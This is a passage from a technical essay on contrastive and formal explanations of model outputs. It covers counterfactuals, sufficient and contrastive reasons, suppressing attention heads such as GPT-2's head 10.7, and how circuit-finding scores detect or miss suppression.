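*Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues, 2018) expresses the difference as rules for tabular data. The method collects examples similar to the input, labels them with the model's own outputs, and trains a small decision tree to separate examples labeled as the foil from the rest. It finds the leaf that contains the input and the nearest leaf that predicts the foil. The explanation consists of the conditions that lead to the foil's leaf but not to the input's.

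The explanations averaged 1.33 conditions across three datasets. The trees matched the models' outputs with an average score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect, so a rule can still be wrong about a particular input.

Their sample dialogue may contain such an error. A user asks why a model identified an iris as Setosa and not Versicolor. The reply is that, for Versicolor, the petals would have to be at most 0.8 cm wide and the sepals more than 3.3 cm wide. But in the well-known iris dataset, every Setosa has petals narrower than 0.8 cm and every Versicolor has wider ones. The example therefore seems to have the two species the wrong way round, which would make the explanation inaccurate even though it names the right foil.

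### Reasons that fix an output and reasons that can change it

The methods so far search for one change to the input that changes the output. Researchers in formal explanation instead define exactly which parts of an input determine the output. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of features that, if held fixed, guarantees the output whatever values the other features take. A contrastive reason is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the output while the other features stay fixed. In both definitions, "minimal" means that no smaller set within it would do.

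Suppose a model outputs 1 when x1 AND (x2 OR x3) is true, and the input is (1, 1, 1):

| Features | If they stay fixed, must the output stay 1? | If only they change, can the output become 0? |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | No: x2 and x3 could both become 0 | Yes |
| {2} | No: x1 could become 0 | No: x3 is still 1 |
| {3} | No: x1 could become 0 | No: x2 is still 1 |
| {1, 2} | Yes | Yes, but {1} is enough |
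| {1, 3} | Yes | Yes, but {1} is enough |
| {2, 3} | No: x1 could become 0 | Yes |

The sufficient reasons are therefore {1, 2} and {1, 3}, and the contrastive reasons are {1} and {2, 3}. Each sufficient reason shares a feature with every contrastive reason. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proved that this always holds, and that the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive reason, and vice versa.

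A set of features is sufficient exactly when it overlaps with every contrastive reason. If a sufficient set shared no feature with some contrastive reason, one could change the features in that reason while keeping the sufficient set fixed. The fixed set would guarantee the same output, but some change to the other features would alter it, which is a contradiction. Conversely, if a set overlaps with every contrastive reason, the features outside it contain no contrastive reason, so changing them cannot alter the output and the set is sufficient.

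The complete list of one kind of reason therefore determines the complete list of the other, so "why this output?" and "why not some other output?" have equivalent answers. But users normally see only one reason. Someone who sees {1, 2} might think that changing x2 would change the output, when x3 would keep it at 1.

### Ruling out every rival without naming one

Sufficient reasons are the best argument for explaining an output without a foil. In the invented picture, the ears alone are a sufficient reason for "cat", because "cat" has the highest logit whether or not the fur and leash are present. This explanation leaves out the fur, which ranked first in the single-output attribution, without anyone having to name "dog" as the foil. But finding a sufficient reason still involves the rival outputs, because one must check that none of them wins for any combination of the other features.

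Even so, a sufficient reason may not answer a question about a specific rival. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe a borrower who will only accept a loan at a low interest rate. If the lender tells her that a higher income would get her a high-interest loan, she learns nothing about how to get the one she wants. An invented lender might decide as follows:

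| | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| High debt | Refusal | High-interest loan |
| Low debt | Refusal | Low-interest loan |

Suppose a model refuses a loan to a woman with a low income and high debt. Her income is the only sufficient reason for the refusal, since her debt makes no difference while her income is low. It is also the only contrastive reason, because raising her income would get her some kind of loan. But neither explanation mentions her debt, which alone would rule out a low-interest loan.

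"Some other output" is therefore a weaker foil than the low-interest loan. Ignatiev and colleagues note that their theorem covers only the weaker kind, though they can adapt their algorithm to find changes that lead to a named output. In this example, the theorem applies again if one groups the possible results into "low-interest loan" and "anything else", but that grouping depends on naming the low-interest loan as the foil. Low income and high debt are then each a sufficient reason for not getting the low-interest loan, and the contrastive reason is that both would have to change.

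### The cost of a guarantee

Sufficient reasons also tend to be long and hard to compute. To show that a set of features is sufficient, an algorithm has to establish that no change to the other features would alter the output, whereas one example is enough to show that a change can alter it.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proved that finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for decision trees, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time in every case. For neural networks, even checking whether a given set of features is sufficient is co-NP-complete, and finding the smallest such set is in a class of problems that researchers believe is harder still. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reports that finding a smallest contrastive reason takes polynomial time for decision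 trees but is NP-hard for neural networks. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that an algorithm can even list every contrastive reason for a decision tree in polynomial time.

These results describe the worst cases. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) measured what happens in practice. They explained 3,755 predictions by ensembles of decision trees, and the same number by small neural networks, on 21 datasets with between 7 and 60 features. They looked for reasons from which no feature could be dropped, which is easier than finding the smallest possible reasons.

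They also introduced a stronger kind of counterfactual, which lists the features that must change, their new values and the features that must stay the same. All other features can take any value without affecting the result. For the invented borrower, the counterfactual would be that raising her income leads to a high-interest loan as long as her debt stays high.

| Average per prediction | Features, tree ensembles | Seconds | Features, neural networks | Seconds |
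|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reason | 9.0 | 1.5 | 19.7 | 0.24 |
| Contrastive reason | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.06 |
| Stronger counterfactual, including features that must stay fixed | 10.2 | 2.1 | 22.6 | 0.31 |

At least half of the contrastive reasons contained only one feature, so they are much easier to read. But most of that advantage disappears when the explanation must also guarantee the result, which suggests that non-contrastive explanations are longer because they guarantee the result, not because they leave out the foil.

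The computation was fast, but the largest of these networks had 1,121 parameters, while the small language model in the Shakespearean itinerary example has 0.6 billion. These results don't show that anyone could compute such guarantees for a language model.

A common way to shorten sufficient reasons is to require only that the output stay the same with some probability, such as 95%, when the other features vary at random. Bassan and colleagues point out that fixing one more feature can then lower that probability. For decision trees, finding a set from which no feature can be dropped becomes NP-hard, although it takes polynomial time when the output must always stay the same. The weaker guarantee also doesn't rule out every competing output. If the model answers "dog" in all of the remaining 5% of cases, the explanation fails to rule out the alternative the user is most likely to ask about.

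### Many counterfactuals for one decision

A decision usually has many possible counterfactual explanations. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva tried to list every input that changed a tree ensemble's output while altering as few features as possible. They treated feature values as the same if the trees did not distinguish them. In the 3,327 cases they completed within five minutes, the number of such inputs ranged from 1 to 17,697, with a median of 19.

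Sufficient reasons can also be numerous. In their 2020 experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues found an average of 59 sufficient reasons and 67 contrastive reasons per case in a dataset of German credit applicants. Someone who rejects counterfactuals because there are too many of them should doubt sufficient reasons too.

Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. Barocas and colleagues reply that whoever selects them gains power over an applicant. For example, a lender could explain how to qualify for the interest rate most profitable to itself. Showing many more options would reduce this power but could also reveal the model, which companies may want to keep secret.

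Which counterfactual is nearest depends on how one measures distance. Barocas and colleagues imagine two lenders, one whose data make a year of employment equivalent to $5,000 of income and another whose data make it equivalent to $10,000. If an applicant could qualify with either one more year of employment or $8,000 more in income, the first lender would suggest working another year and the second would suggest earning more, even if their models made identical decisions.

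The distance measure also affects whether a counterfactual makes sense. When Wachter and colleagues used plain squared distance on the law students, one counterfactual required a grade average of −1.6 and another required 8.4. In image classifiers, the nearest counterfactual may change the image too slightly for a person to see. Wachter and colleagues warn that counterfactuals for images will be unreliable until researchers can better describe what real images look like.

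A realistic change may still be bad advice. In another example from Barocas and colleagues, an applicant learns that a higher income would get him a loan, so he moves to a better-paid job. The move resets his length of employment to zero, and because the model also uses that factor, the lender refuses him again. The stronger counterfactual of Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva would help here, because it would show whether his length of employment had to stay the same. But it would not show that he could not change his income without affecting his length of employment.

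These objections are more serious for advice than for explanation. The law student cannot change race, but can use the knowledge that race was part of the counterfactual to contest the prediction. Making counterfactuals easier to act on can make them worse explanations. Barocas and colleagues point out that a method that looks for the easiest changes might hide that a decision depended largely on race.

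### What a change does not show about the weighing of evidence

If changing a feature was necessary for a counterfactual to reach a new result, that feature mattered. But Wachter and colleagues warn against treating an unchanged feature as evidence that the model ignored it. In the final version of the law school test, the counterfactuals for both Black students changed their race, but those for the three white students did not, even though the same model made all five predictions.

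Even a complete list of sufficient and contrastive reasons can omit evidence that the model used. In the invented picture, the ears are the only reason of either kind. The leash is left out because it could not change the answer while the ears were present.

This happens because the definitions depend only on which output has the highest score. The arbitrary shifts that affect attributions of single logits therefore don't affect these reasons, but the reasons also don't show how close the decision was. Multiplying every logit in the invented classifier by 10 would raise the probability of "cat" from 0.62 to 0.99 but leave every sufficient and contrastive reason unchanged.

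US credit law instead requires lenders to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, in practice no more than four. Official guidance suggests finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for either all applicants or those who only just qualified. Barocas and colleagues note that this can reveal serious marks against an applicant that a counterfactual would omit because something else was easier to change. But the applicant may not learn how much these factors would have to change, or even in which direction.

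## Attention heads that push against an output

Researchers have to intervene on a model's internal parts to find out how it weighted the evidence, because changing the input does not show this. In several language models, they have found attention heads that mainly lower the logit of some output, sometimes the one the model then produces.

### The name-completion circuit

The best-studied example is the task of completing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, does this. On 100,000 such sentences built from 15 templates, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The logit difference between the two names averaged 3.56, and a gap of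 that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

For each head, Wang and colleagues replaced its direct contribution to the logits with its activity on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how much the logit difference changed. They then looked for the earlier heads that the important ones depended on, and found a circuit of 26 heads.

Some of these heads act at the second "John" and detect that the name has occurred before. Others, which Wang and colleagues call S-inhibition heads, carry this information to the end of the sentence, where they steer a third group, the name movers, away from "John". The name movers instead attend to "Mary" (they take information from that position) and raise that name's logit. To check that the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would output if it attended to a single name.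 That name was among the five outputs with the highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (head 7 of layer 10 and head 10 of layer 11, counting from zero), attend to names in the same way but lower those names' logits. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of these heads' outputs, the heads scored 98% on the copying test. In the example, the two heads lower the logit of "Mary", the right answer.

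The S-inhibition heads and these negative heads both work by suppression, but an attribution would treat them differently. The S-inhibition heads keep the name movers' attention off "John". Without them, the name movers attend less to "Mary", so the S-inhibition heads count as support for "Mary". The negative heads count as evidence against "Mary". A signed attribution of the "Mary" logit would show them without any comparison with "John", but a list of supporting parts would leave them out.

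### A good score without the negative heads

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit's faithfulness by replacing all activity outside it with averages. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it reproduced 87% of the full model's value.

They then tried a smaller circuit, without the negative heads or some backup heads described below. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's. By this measure, leaving out the opposing heads makes an explanation no worse. Matching the logit difference is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is complete, because the effects of leaving out supporting and opposing components can cancel.

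A stricter test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then checks whether the two still match. When Wang and colleagues removed whole groups of heads, the 26-head circuit did well and the smaller circuit did badly. But even the 26-head circuit, an unusually detailed explanation, is incomplete. When they searched for the sets of heads whose removal would cause the largest mismatch, they found mismatches of up to 3.09 for this circuit and similarly large ones for the smaller circuit.

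### How head 10.7 suppresses copying

Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative heads help the model hedge, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text instead of a single task and found that it has a more general role. Their example is the phrase "All's fair in love and war":

1. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love", because that word is already in the text.
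2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love". Where it attends depends on which word the model is currently predicting.
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", and "war" becomes more probable.

The same steps explain the head's behaviour in the name task. The name movers predict "Mary", a word already in the sentence, so head 10.7 attends to it and lowers its logit. In this task the copied word is correct, and the head does not lower its logit enough to change the answer. Someone who studied only the name task might wrongly conclude that the head opposes correct answers rather than copied words.

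McDougall and colleagues support this account with three figures:

| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 84.70% | Share of tokens in the vocabulary that are among the ten the head lowers most when it attends only to that token | The head's weights |
| 95.72% | Share of tokens for which a prediction of that token makes the head attend to the same token more than to any other | The head's weights |
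| 76.9% | Share of the head's direct effect on the model's probabilities that copy suppression alone reproduces | Ordinary web text |

The calculations from weights assume an ideal case in which each position in the text carries information about only one token. In real text, in 78.24% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it lowered most, so the ideal case is a reasonable guide to what the head does.

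To obtain the 76.9%, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowered those same tokens. They then measured how far the model's probabilities moved from their normal values, using a standard measure called KL divergence, and compared this with the effect of removing the head's direct contribution altogether:

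share explained = 1 − (average change when only copy suppression remains) / (average change when the head's direct effect is gone)

The 76.9% is the share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains under one measure, not how often the head suppresses copying. In the published version, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) report that the share is only 45% when the effect is measured by how much the head changes the model's loss on each word, in either direction. Many other heads in the last three layers also score above 50% under the same kinds of deletion, though head 10.7 scores highest. The case for copy suppression therefore rests on the figures from the weights as much as on the 76.9%.

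The head is also less consistently useful than the example suggests. It improves the model's predictions on average, but worsens them for almost as many words as it improves them.

### A cause that leaves the winner's logit alone

When "war" wins, part of the reason may be that head 10.7 lowered "love". Suppose that before the head acts, "love" has a logit of 5 and "war" has 4.5, while every other word has a negligible probability. If the head subtracts 1 from "love" and does nothing to "war", the probability of "war" rises from 0.38 to 0.62. How much an explanation credits the head with depends on the score it explains:

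| Score | Head's contribution |
|---|---|
| Logit of "war" | 0 |
| Natural logarithm of the probability of "war" | 0.5 |
| Logit of "war" minus logit of "love" | 1 |
| Logit of "war" minus logit of "peace" | 0 |

An attribution of the "war" logit misses the head that made "war" win, because the head lowered the logit of "love" and left that of "war" unchanged. Including opposing evidence doesn't help, since the head did not oppose "war". This case is harder than the leash example, where the leash had at least some effect in an attribution of "cat" alone. The head does affect the log probability of "war", but only a comparison with "love" identifies which word the head suppressed.

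A real head's output changes many logits, so its contribution to "war" would rarely be exactly zero. But the simplification is fairly accurate, since McDougall and colleagues still reproduced 81.1% of the head's effect when they kept only the part of its output that lowered the logits of the tokens it attended to.

Something similar happens in the name task in a different family of models. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, examined three Pythia models at different points in training. Early on, the models preferred the repeated name, "John". At its worst, the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, chose the right name only 32% of the time, partly because some of its heads were already copying "John". The head that would later do most to prevent this then gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John". That share rose to 85% a thousand training steps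 later and to 93% by the end of training, when the head strongly lowered the logit of "John".

To test this head's effect, Dahiya and Blondin put its final weights into the early model and left the rest unchanged. The average logit difference rose from −0.75 to 0.85, and the model chose the right name 69% of the time. When they replaced the head's output in the finished model with an average, the logit difference fell from 3.79 to 1.13. To the extent that this head works by lowering "John", an explanation of the "Mary" logit alone would leave out one of the main reasons the model answers "Mary".

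A model can also make an output less likely by promoting many others. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) found that, on prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", most attention heads in the last layer promote frequent tokens such as "and" and "a", which lowers the probability of "Paris". The last layer's feed-forward network (MLP) also moves the prediction away from the answer and towards an average token. Counteracting both effects in GPT-2 small raised the average probability of the right capital from 5.53% to 25.93%.

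An attribution of the "Paris" logit could miss the heads that raise "and" and "a". Contrasting "Paris" with one foil would recover only a fraction of their effect, because the probability goes to many words at once. A score that covers all the rivals, such as the log-probability of "Paris", suits this case better.

### Why ablation misjudges importance

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads do the most to raise the logit of "Mary". Later parts of the model made up for the damage to earlier ones, an effect researchers call self-repair.

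Copy suppression is one reason ablation can understate the name movers' contribution. The negative heads lower the logit for "Mary" because the name movers predict it, so removing the name movers leaves the negative heads less to suppress. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the logit gap between "Mary" and "John", and the negative heads subtract 1.5. If the negative heads subtract only 0.5 once the name movers are removed, the gap falls by 2, even though the name movers had added 3.

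Backup heads do the rest of the repair identified so far. They normally attend less to a name that the name movers are already copying. When the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and copy that name.

McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later part's contribution to the logit difference changed when the name movers were removed, then divided by the total change across all the later parts to get its share of the repair. The two negative heads accounted for 39%. The paper only partly explains how this works. If the negative and backup heads responded simply to how strongly the model was predicting "Mary", removing that signal from their input should have stopped the repair, but for most backup heads it made little difference.

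Self-repair also hides the importance of the negative heads themselves. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 both suppress copying, so when head 10.7 is removed, more copying is left for head 11.10 to suppress, and it partly replaces head 10.7.

Ablating a part shows how the output would change without it, after later parts have adjusted. This is useful to know, but it differs from how much the part contributed when the model ran normally. Ranking heads by ablation would place the name movers far too low as an explanation of why the model answered "Mary". Naming a foil does not solve this problem, because the 5% is already a change in the difference between "Mary" and "John". Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring each head's direct contribution in the intact model, though this leaves out the head's effects through later parts.

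### True answers against false statements in the prompt

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also matter when a prompt contradicts something the model learned in training. Ortu and colleagues gave GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The models usually repeated the false answer. Some heads favoured the true answer over the false one, and strengthening them made the models give the true answer about half the time.

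In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment. In GPT-2, they multiplied the attention that heads 10.7 and 11.10 gave to the false answer. With normal attention, the model gave the true answer to 412 of 10,000 prompts. This rose to 5,032 with five times the attention and 5,274 with ten times. At a hundred times, the model mostly produced neither answer.

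Ortu and colleagues had suggested that such heads suppress false statements. To test whether the heads instead suppress copying of any kind, Campregher and colleagues replaced the false answer in each prompt with the true one. Strengthening the heads should then do little if they act only against falsehoods, but it made both models give the true answer less often. When the researchers multiplied the attention by ten, the rate fell below 70% in each model. When Pythia did not repeat the true answer, it mostly produced "the" or "also".

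The heads also seem to contribute little to recalling the answer. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the true answer was part of the subject's name. With ten times the normal attention, the model gave the true answer to 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the rest. Suppressing the false answer helps only if something else in the model supports the true one.

The episode shows how contrastive scores can obscure what a head does. Both teams judged heads by the difference between the logits of the two answers. A head that lowers the logit of "Indonesian" by 1 gets the same score as a head that raises the logit of "English" by 1, so it is easy to describe the first as recalling facts, as Ortu and colleagues did when they called these heads "factual recall heads". The score correctly identifies which answer a head favours, but to find out how, one also needs the head's effect on each logit separately.

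Averaging over a whole dataset can also hide a head's effect. One head in Pythia-6.9B had an average effect of only 0.03 on the logit difference, but the standard deviation across prompts was 0.78. The head favoured the false answer for some kinds of question and the true answer for others.

### Building the right answer or suppressing the wrong one

A language model might handle negation by suppressing some outputs. To complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", it could raise the logits of animals in general and then lower those of frogs and newts. Or it could construct a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly raises the logit of "mammal". *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) examines Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for both mechanisms.

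Zhou and colleagues examined which words the middle attention layers of the Llama model promoted or lowered most. In more than 80% of examples, the promoted words included one related to the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not a gas". In more than 30%, the lowered words included one for the concept itself, such as "Europeans" for "not in Europe". Both patterns were most common around layer 14, and disabling attention there sharply reduced accuracy. They conclude that the models use both mechanisms but rely more on construction.

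There is good evidence that both mechanisms exist, but more limited evidence about which is stronger. The percentages measure how often a related word appeared, as judged by another language model, not how far each mechanism moved the logits. Disabling the attention layer removes both mechanisms at once, so this experiment cannot separate their effects either.

Zhou and colleagues also found attention in later layers that worked against the negation. The six models were 92% to 97% accurate on ordinary prompts but only 45% to 58% accurate on negated ones. In at least 95% of cases, adding the negation still moved the logit difference in the right direction. Switching off attention from a late layer onwards raised Llama's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. When such a model completes "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird", a list of what supported "bird" would suggest that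 the model ignored the negation, although it may have computed the right answer and then overridden it.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) give a somewhat different account in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* They asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" They examined mainly Gemma 3-12B and found that heads which normally retrieve "Madrid" become less active when the question contains "not". Other heads promote city names in general, and certain neurons promote a particular city such as "Paris". Those neurons tend to promote the same few candidates whatever the original answer was, which would be unexpected if the model had worked out what "not Madrid" covers.

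The difference may come from the questions. "Not a gas" leaves few options, so a model can learn what it implies, whereas "not the capital of Spain" leaves almost every city in the world. But both studies suggest that promoting a new answer matters more than suppressing the old one. When Yoon and colleagues took cases where the model had wrongly repeated its original answer and removed what the selected heads contributed to that answer, the model still gave it 94.9% of the time. Doubling the change in the selected neurons reduced this to 58.6%.

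This finding also shows a limit of comparing two outputs. When Gemma successfully changed its answer, one important head gave 36.3% of its attention to words such as "Spain" in the ordinary question and 8.6% in the negated one. An attribution for the negated question alone, even one that compared "Paris" with "Madrid", would show the head giving "Madrid" a little support, but not that it normally gives much more. Seeing that "not" had weakened that support requires comparing the question with and without "not", as well as comparing the two outputs.

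### How far the small models are a guide

Much of the detailed evidence comes from GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. The name-completion circuit does not seem to carry over to larger models. In Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, McDougall and colleagues found no division between heads that pushed toward the right name and heads that pushed against it. They did find copy suppression in several model families, including Pythia models of more than 6 billion parameters and both Llama-2 models, but individual heads in Llama-2 had much weaker effects. They suggest that models with more heads spread the suppression among them. If so, a list of the most important heads would become less informative as models grow, even if the total amount of suppression stayed the same.

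Other kinds of opposition have turned up in mid-sized models. Lv and colleagues found that the last layer suppresses correct answers in models up to Llama-2 7B, and the two negation studies traced competing mechanisms in models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. So it is reasonable to expect larger models to contain parts that work against each other, but not a counterpart of head 10.7. Most of these studies used short prompts with a single expected word, so they don't establish how often such parts decide an answer in everyday use.

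The evidence on the leading commercial models is only behavioural. Among questions whose ordinary version the model had answered correctly, Yoon and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer to 52% of the negated versions and Claude Sonnet 5 to 40%. Failures like these could come from suppression that is too weak, as in Gemma, but they could equally come from a model that barely processes the word "not", and we cannot tell which from the answers alone.

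## Which circuit-finding methods detect suppression

Wang and colleagues found GPT-2's negative heads through a long series of hand-designed experiments. This is slow even for a small model, so researchers have developed standard scores and automated searches. Whether these methods find a suppressing part depends on how they score its effect and how they treat negative scores.

### Three ways to score a patch

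In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared the usual scores on the name-completion task. They ran GPT-2 small on ordinary prompts, in which "John" appears twice and "Mary" is the right answer. They then corrupted each prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They ran the corrupted prompt again with one head's activity copied from the ordinary run, and scored how far this moved the output back towards the ordinary one.

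| Score | Effect of the patch |
|---|---|
| Probability | p(Mary) after the patch − p(Mary) before it |
| Logit difference | [z(Mary) − z(John)] after the patch − the same gap before it, as a share of the gap between the ordinary and corrupted runs |
| KL divergence | Distance from the ordinary run's probabilities before the patch − the distance after it |

The KL divergence in the last row is the sum over all possible next words of p × ln(p/q), where p is a word's probability in the ordinary run and q is its probability in the run being compared. Only the logit difference has a foil. The KL divergence covers every possible next word without singling one out.

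### When the answer has little probability left to lose

Zhang and Nanda averaged each head's effect over 500 prompts and flagged every head whose effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean, in either direction. They detected both negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, with either the logit difference or the divergence, but only 10.7 with probability.

Head 11.10 was not flagged because the corrupted run gave "Mary" an average probability of only 0.03. A probability can't be negative, so the lowest possible average effect was −0.03. The mean effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, which put the cutoff at −0.027. To be flagged, a head had to reduce the probability of "Mary" to below 0.003. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, which missed the cutoff even though it cut the probability by almost three quarters, from about 0.03 to about 0.008.

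Logits have no such floor. If no other logit changed, a fall in probability from 0.03 to 0.008 would mean that the logit of "Mary" dropped by about 1.3. On ordinary prompts, where the model gives "Mary" an average probability of 0.48, the same logit drop would lower the probability by about 0.29.

The problem gets worse as the corruption gets stronger. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005. They then found neither negative head using probability, but could still find both using the logit difference. When they instead added random noise to the model's representation of the second "John", the probability was 0.13, high enough for them to detect both heads.

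The floor matters because the patch starts from the corrupted run. If the patch instead copied activity from the corrupted run into the ordinary one, the probability would start at 0.48, and disabling a suppressing head could raise it considerably. Zhang and Nanda did not test this direction.

### The prompts matter as much as the score

The result is less clear-cut in Zhang and Nanda's appendices, where they repeated the experiment with other corruptions and on a second task. In that task, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year.

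| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" changed to "Mary" | 10.7 | 10.7 and 11.10 | 10.7 and 11.10 |
| Noise added to the second "John" | 10.7 and 11.10 | 10.7 and 11.10 | 10.7 and 11.10 |
| First "John" and "Mary" changed to unrelated names | Neither | 10.7 and 11.10 | Neither |
| Noise added to the first "John" and "Mary" | Neither | 10.7 and 11.10 | Neither |
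| Year task, with "45" changed to "01" | Neither | Neither | 10.7 |

The logit difference did best on the name task, but on the year task only the divergence detected head 10.7. A possible reason is the choice of foils. Zhang and Nanda added up the logits of all the years after 45 and subtracted those of all the years before it, leaving out "45" itself. Head 10.7 suppresses words already in the text, and the logit difference could not register any suppression of "45".

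A score can also make a helpful part look like a suppressing one. Head 0.10 normally helps the model notice that a name has occurred twice. When noise was added to the second "John", the head had a large negative effect as measured by both probability and divergence, probably because the noise had disrupted its normal behaviour.

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, consider divergence reasonable, and advise against probability. They prefer the logit difference because some heads may raise the logits of all names equally, and subtracting the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary" keeps those heads out of an explanation of the choice between the two.

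### A search that keeps only what helps

The logit difference gave the opposite result in an automated search. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, which starts with all the connections in a model and works back from the output. At each connection, it substitutes activity from a corrupted prompt and measures how much worse the remaining circuit performs. If performance drops by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection.

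Conmy and colleagues tried this on the name task in GPT-2 small. When the search maximised the logit difference, it found no negative heads at any threshold. When it minimised the divergence from the full model, a threshold of 0.0575 gave a circuit of nine heads, all in Wang and colleagues' circuit, but missed both negative heads. The negative heads appeared at a threshold of 0.00398, where the search kept 443 of 32,923 connections. That circuit also contained many heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported. Some of these may be genuine, since Wang and colleagues' hand-made circuit is incomplete, but a reader could not easily pick out the suppressing heads.

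Zhang and Nanda found both heads with the logit difference because they looked for large effects in either direction. The search instead deletes a connection when:

logit difference with the connection − logit difference without it < threshold

Suppose a head lowers the gap between "Mary" and "John" by 1.5. Deleting the head raises the gap, so its score is −1.5. The negative score correctly reflects the suppression, but the search discards the head because −1.5 is below every positive threshold. Naming a foil therefore does not help detect suppression if the method keeps only components that favour the fact over the foil.

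A circuit-finding method can return a circuit that does the task much better than the full model. Conmy and colleagues found small circuits with logit differences above 15, while the full model's was 4.11 on their prompts. Such a circuit leaves out whatever limited the model's preference for "Mary".

Divergence avoids this because any departure from the full model's output counts as a loss. But it still gives suppressing parts less weight, at least when the model already favours the right answer. Suppose only "Mary" and "John" have any real probability and the gap between them is 3.5. Deleting a head that adds 1.5 to the gap gives a divergence of 0.053, while deleting a head that subtracts 1.5 gives only 0.021. A threshold of 0.03 would keep the first head and delete the second, although they affect the gap equally. "Mary" already has a probability of 0.97, so widening the gap further changes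 the probabilities little. This may be part of why the negative heads appeared only at a low threshold.

Conmy and colleagues also tried two rules that do not favour supporting parts. The first kept connections that brought the circuit's logit difference closer to the full model's. This was unstable, and in one run of an early version the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. Once it exceeded the model's, the search began to delete connections it would otherwise have kept. The second rule kept any connection whose deletion changed the logit difference enough, in either direction. This should help find suppressing parts, but the rule recovered the hand-made circuit even less well than maximising the logit difference did.

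### What a logit difference leaves out

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the logit difference may rise because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell. As with the heads that favoured "English" over "Indonesian", you can tell which happened only by checking each logit separately.

The patch may also lower the wrong answer's probability by damaging the model. The corrupted prompt usually makes the wrong answer very probable, so any damage that evens out the model's output will lower that probability. Suppose the gap is 3.5 on the ordinary prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one. A patch that only evened out the output, halving the gap to −1.75, would appear to restore a quarter of the model's normal behaviour.

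Parts that raise or lower both answers equally cancel out, as the fur did in the comparison of "cat" with "dog". A part that suppressed both names equally in favour of "the" would therefore not be detected.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several scores, which takes little compute once the model has run, though they trust the logit difference most when the scores conflict. They call negative parts an "unsolved problem" for judging circuits, because a circuit without them can seem to explain the model's whole performance, as Wang and colleagues' smaller circuit did. Measuring divergence would reveal the omission, but it would also register many changes in the output unrelated to the task.

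### Two scores in a newer benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, compares circuit-finding methods with two scores that treat suppression differently. Each method ranks a model's parts or connections, and the benchmark uses the ranking to build circuits of increasing size. It measures each circuit's faithfulness, where 1 means the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance is the area between that curve and 1, so 0 is best.

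*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a research competition, suggests using the performance ratio to find the parts of a model that help it perform well. It describes the distance as more useful for explaining the whole algorithm behind a behaviour, including unwanted behaviour.

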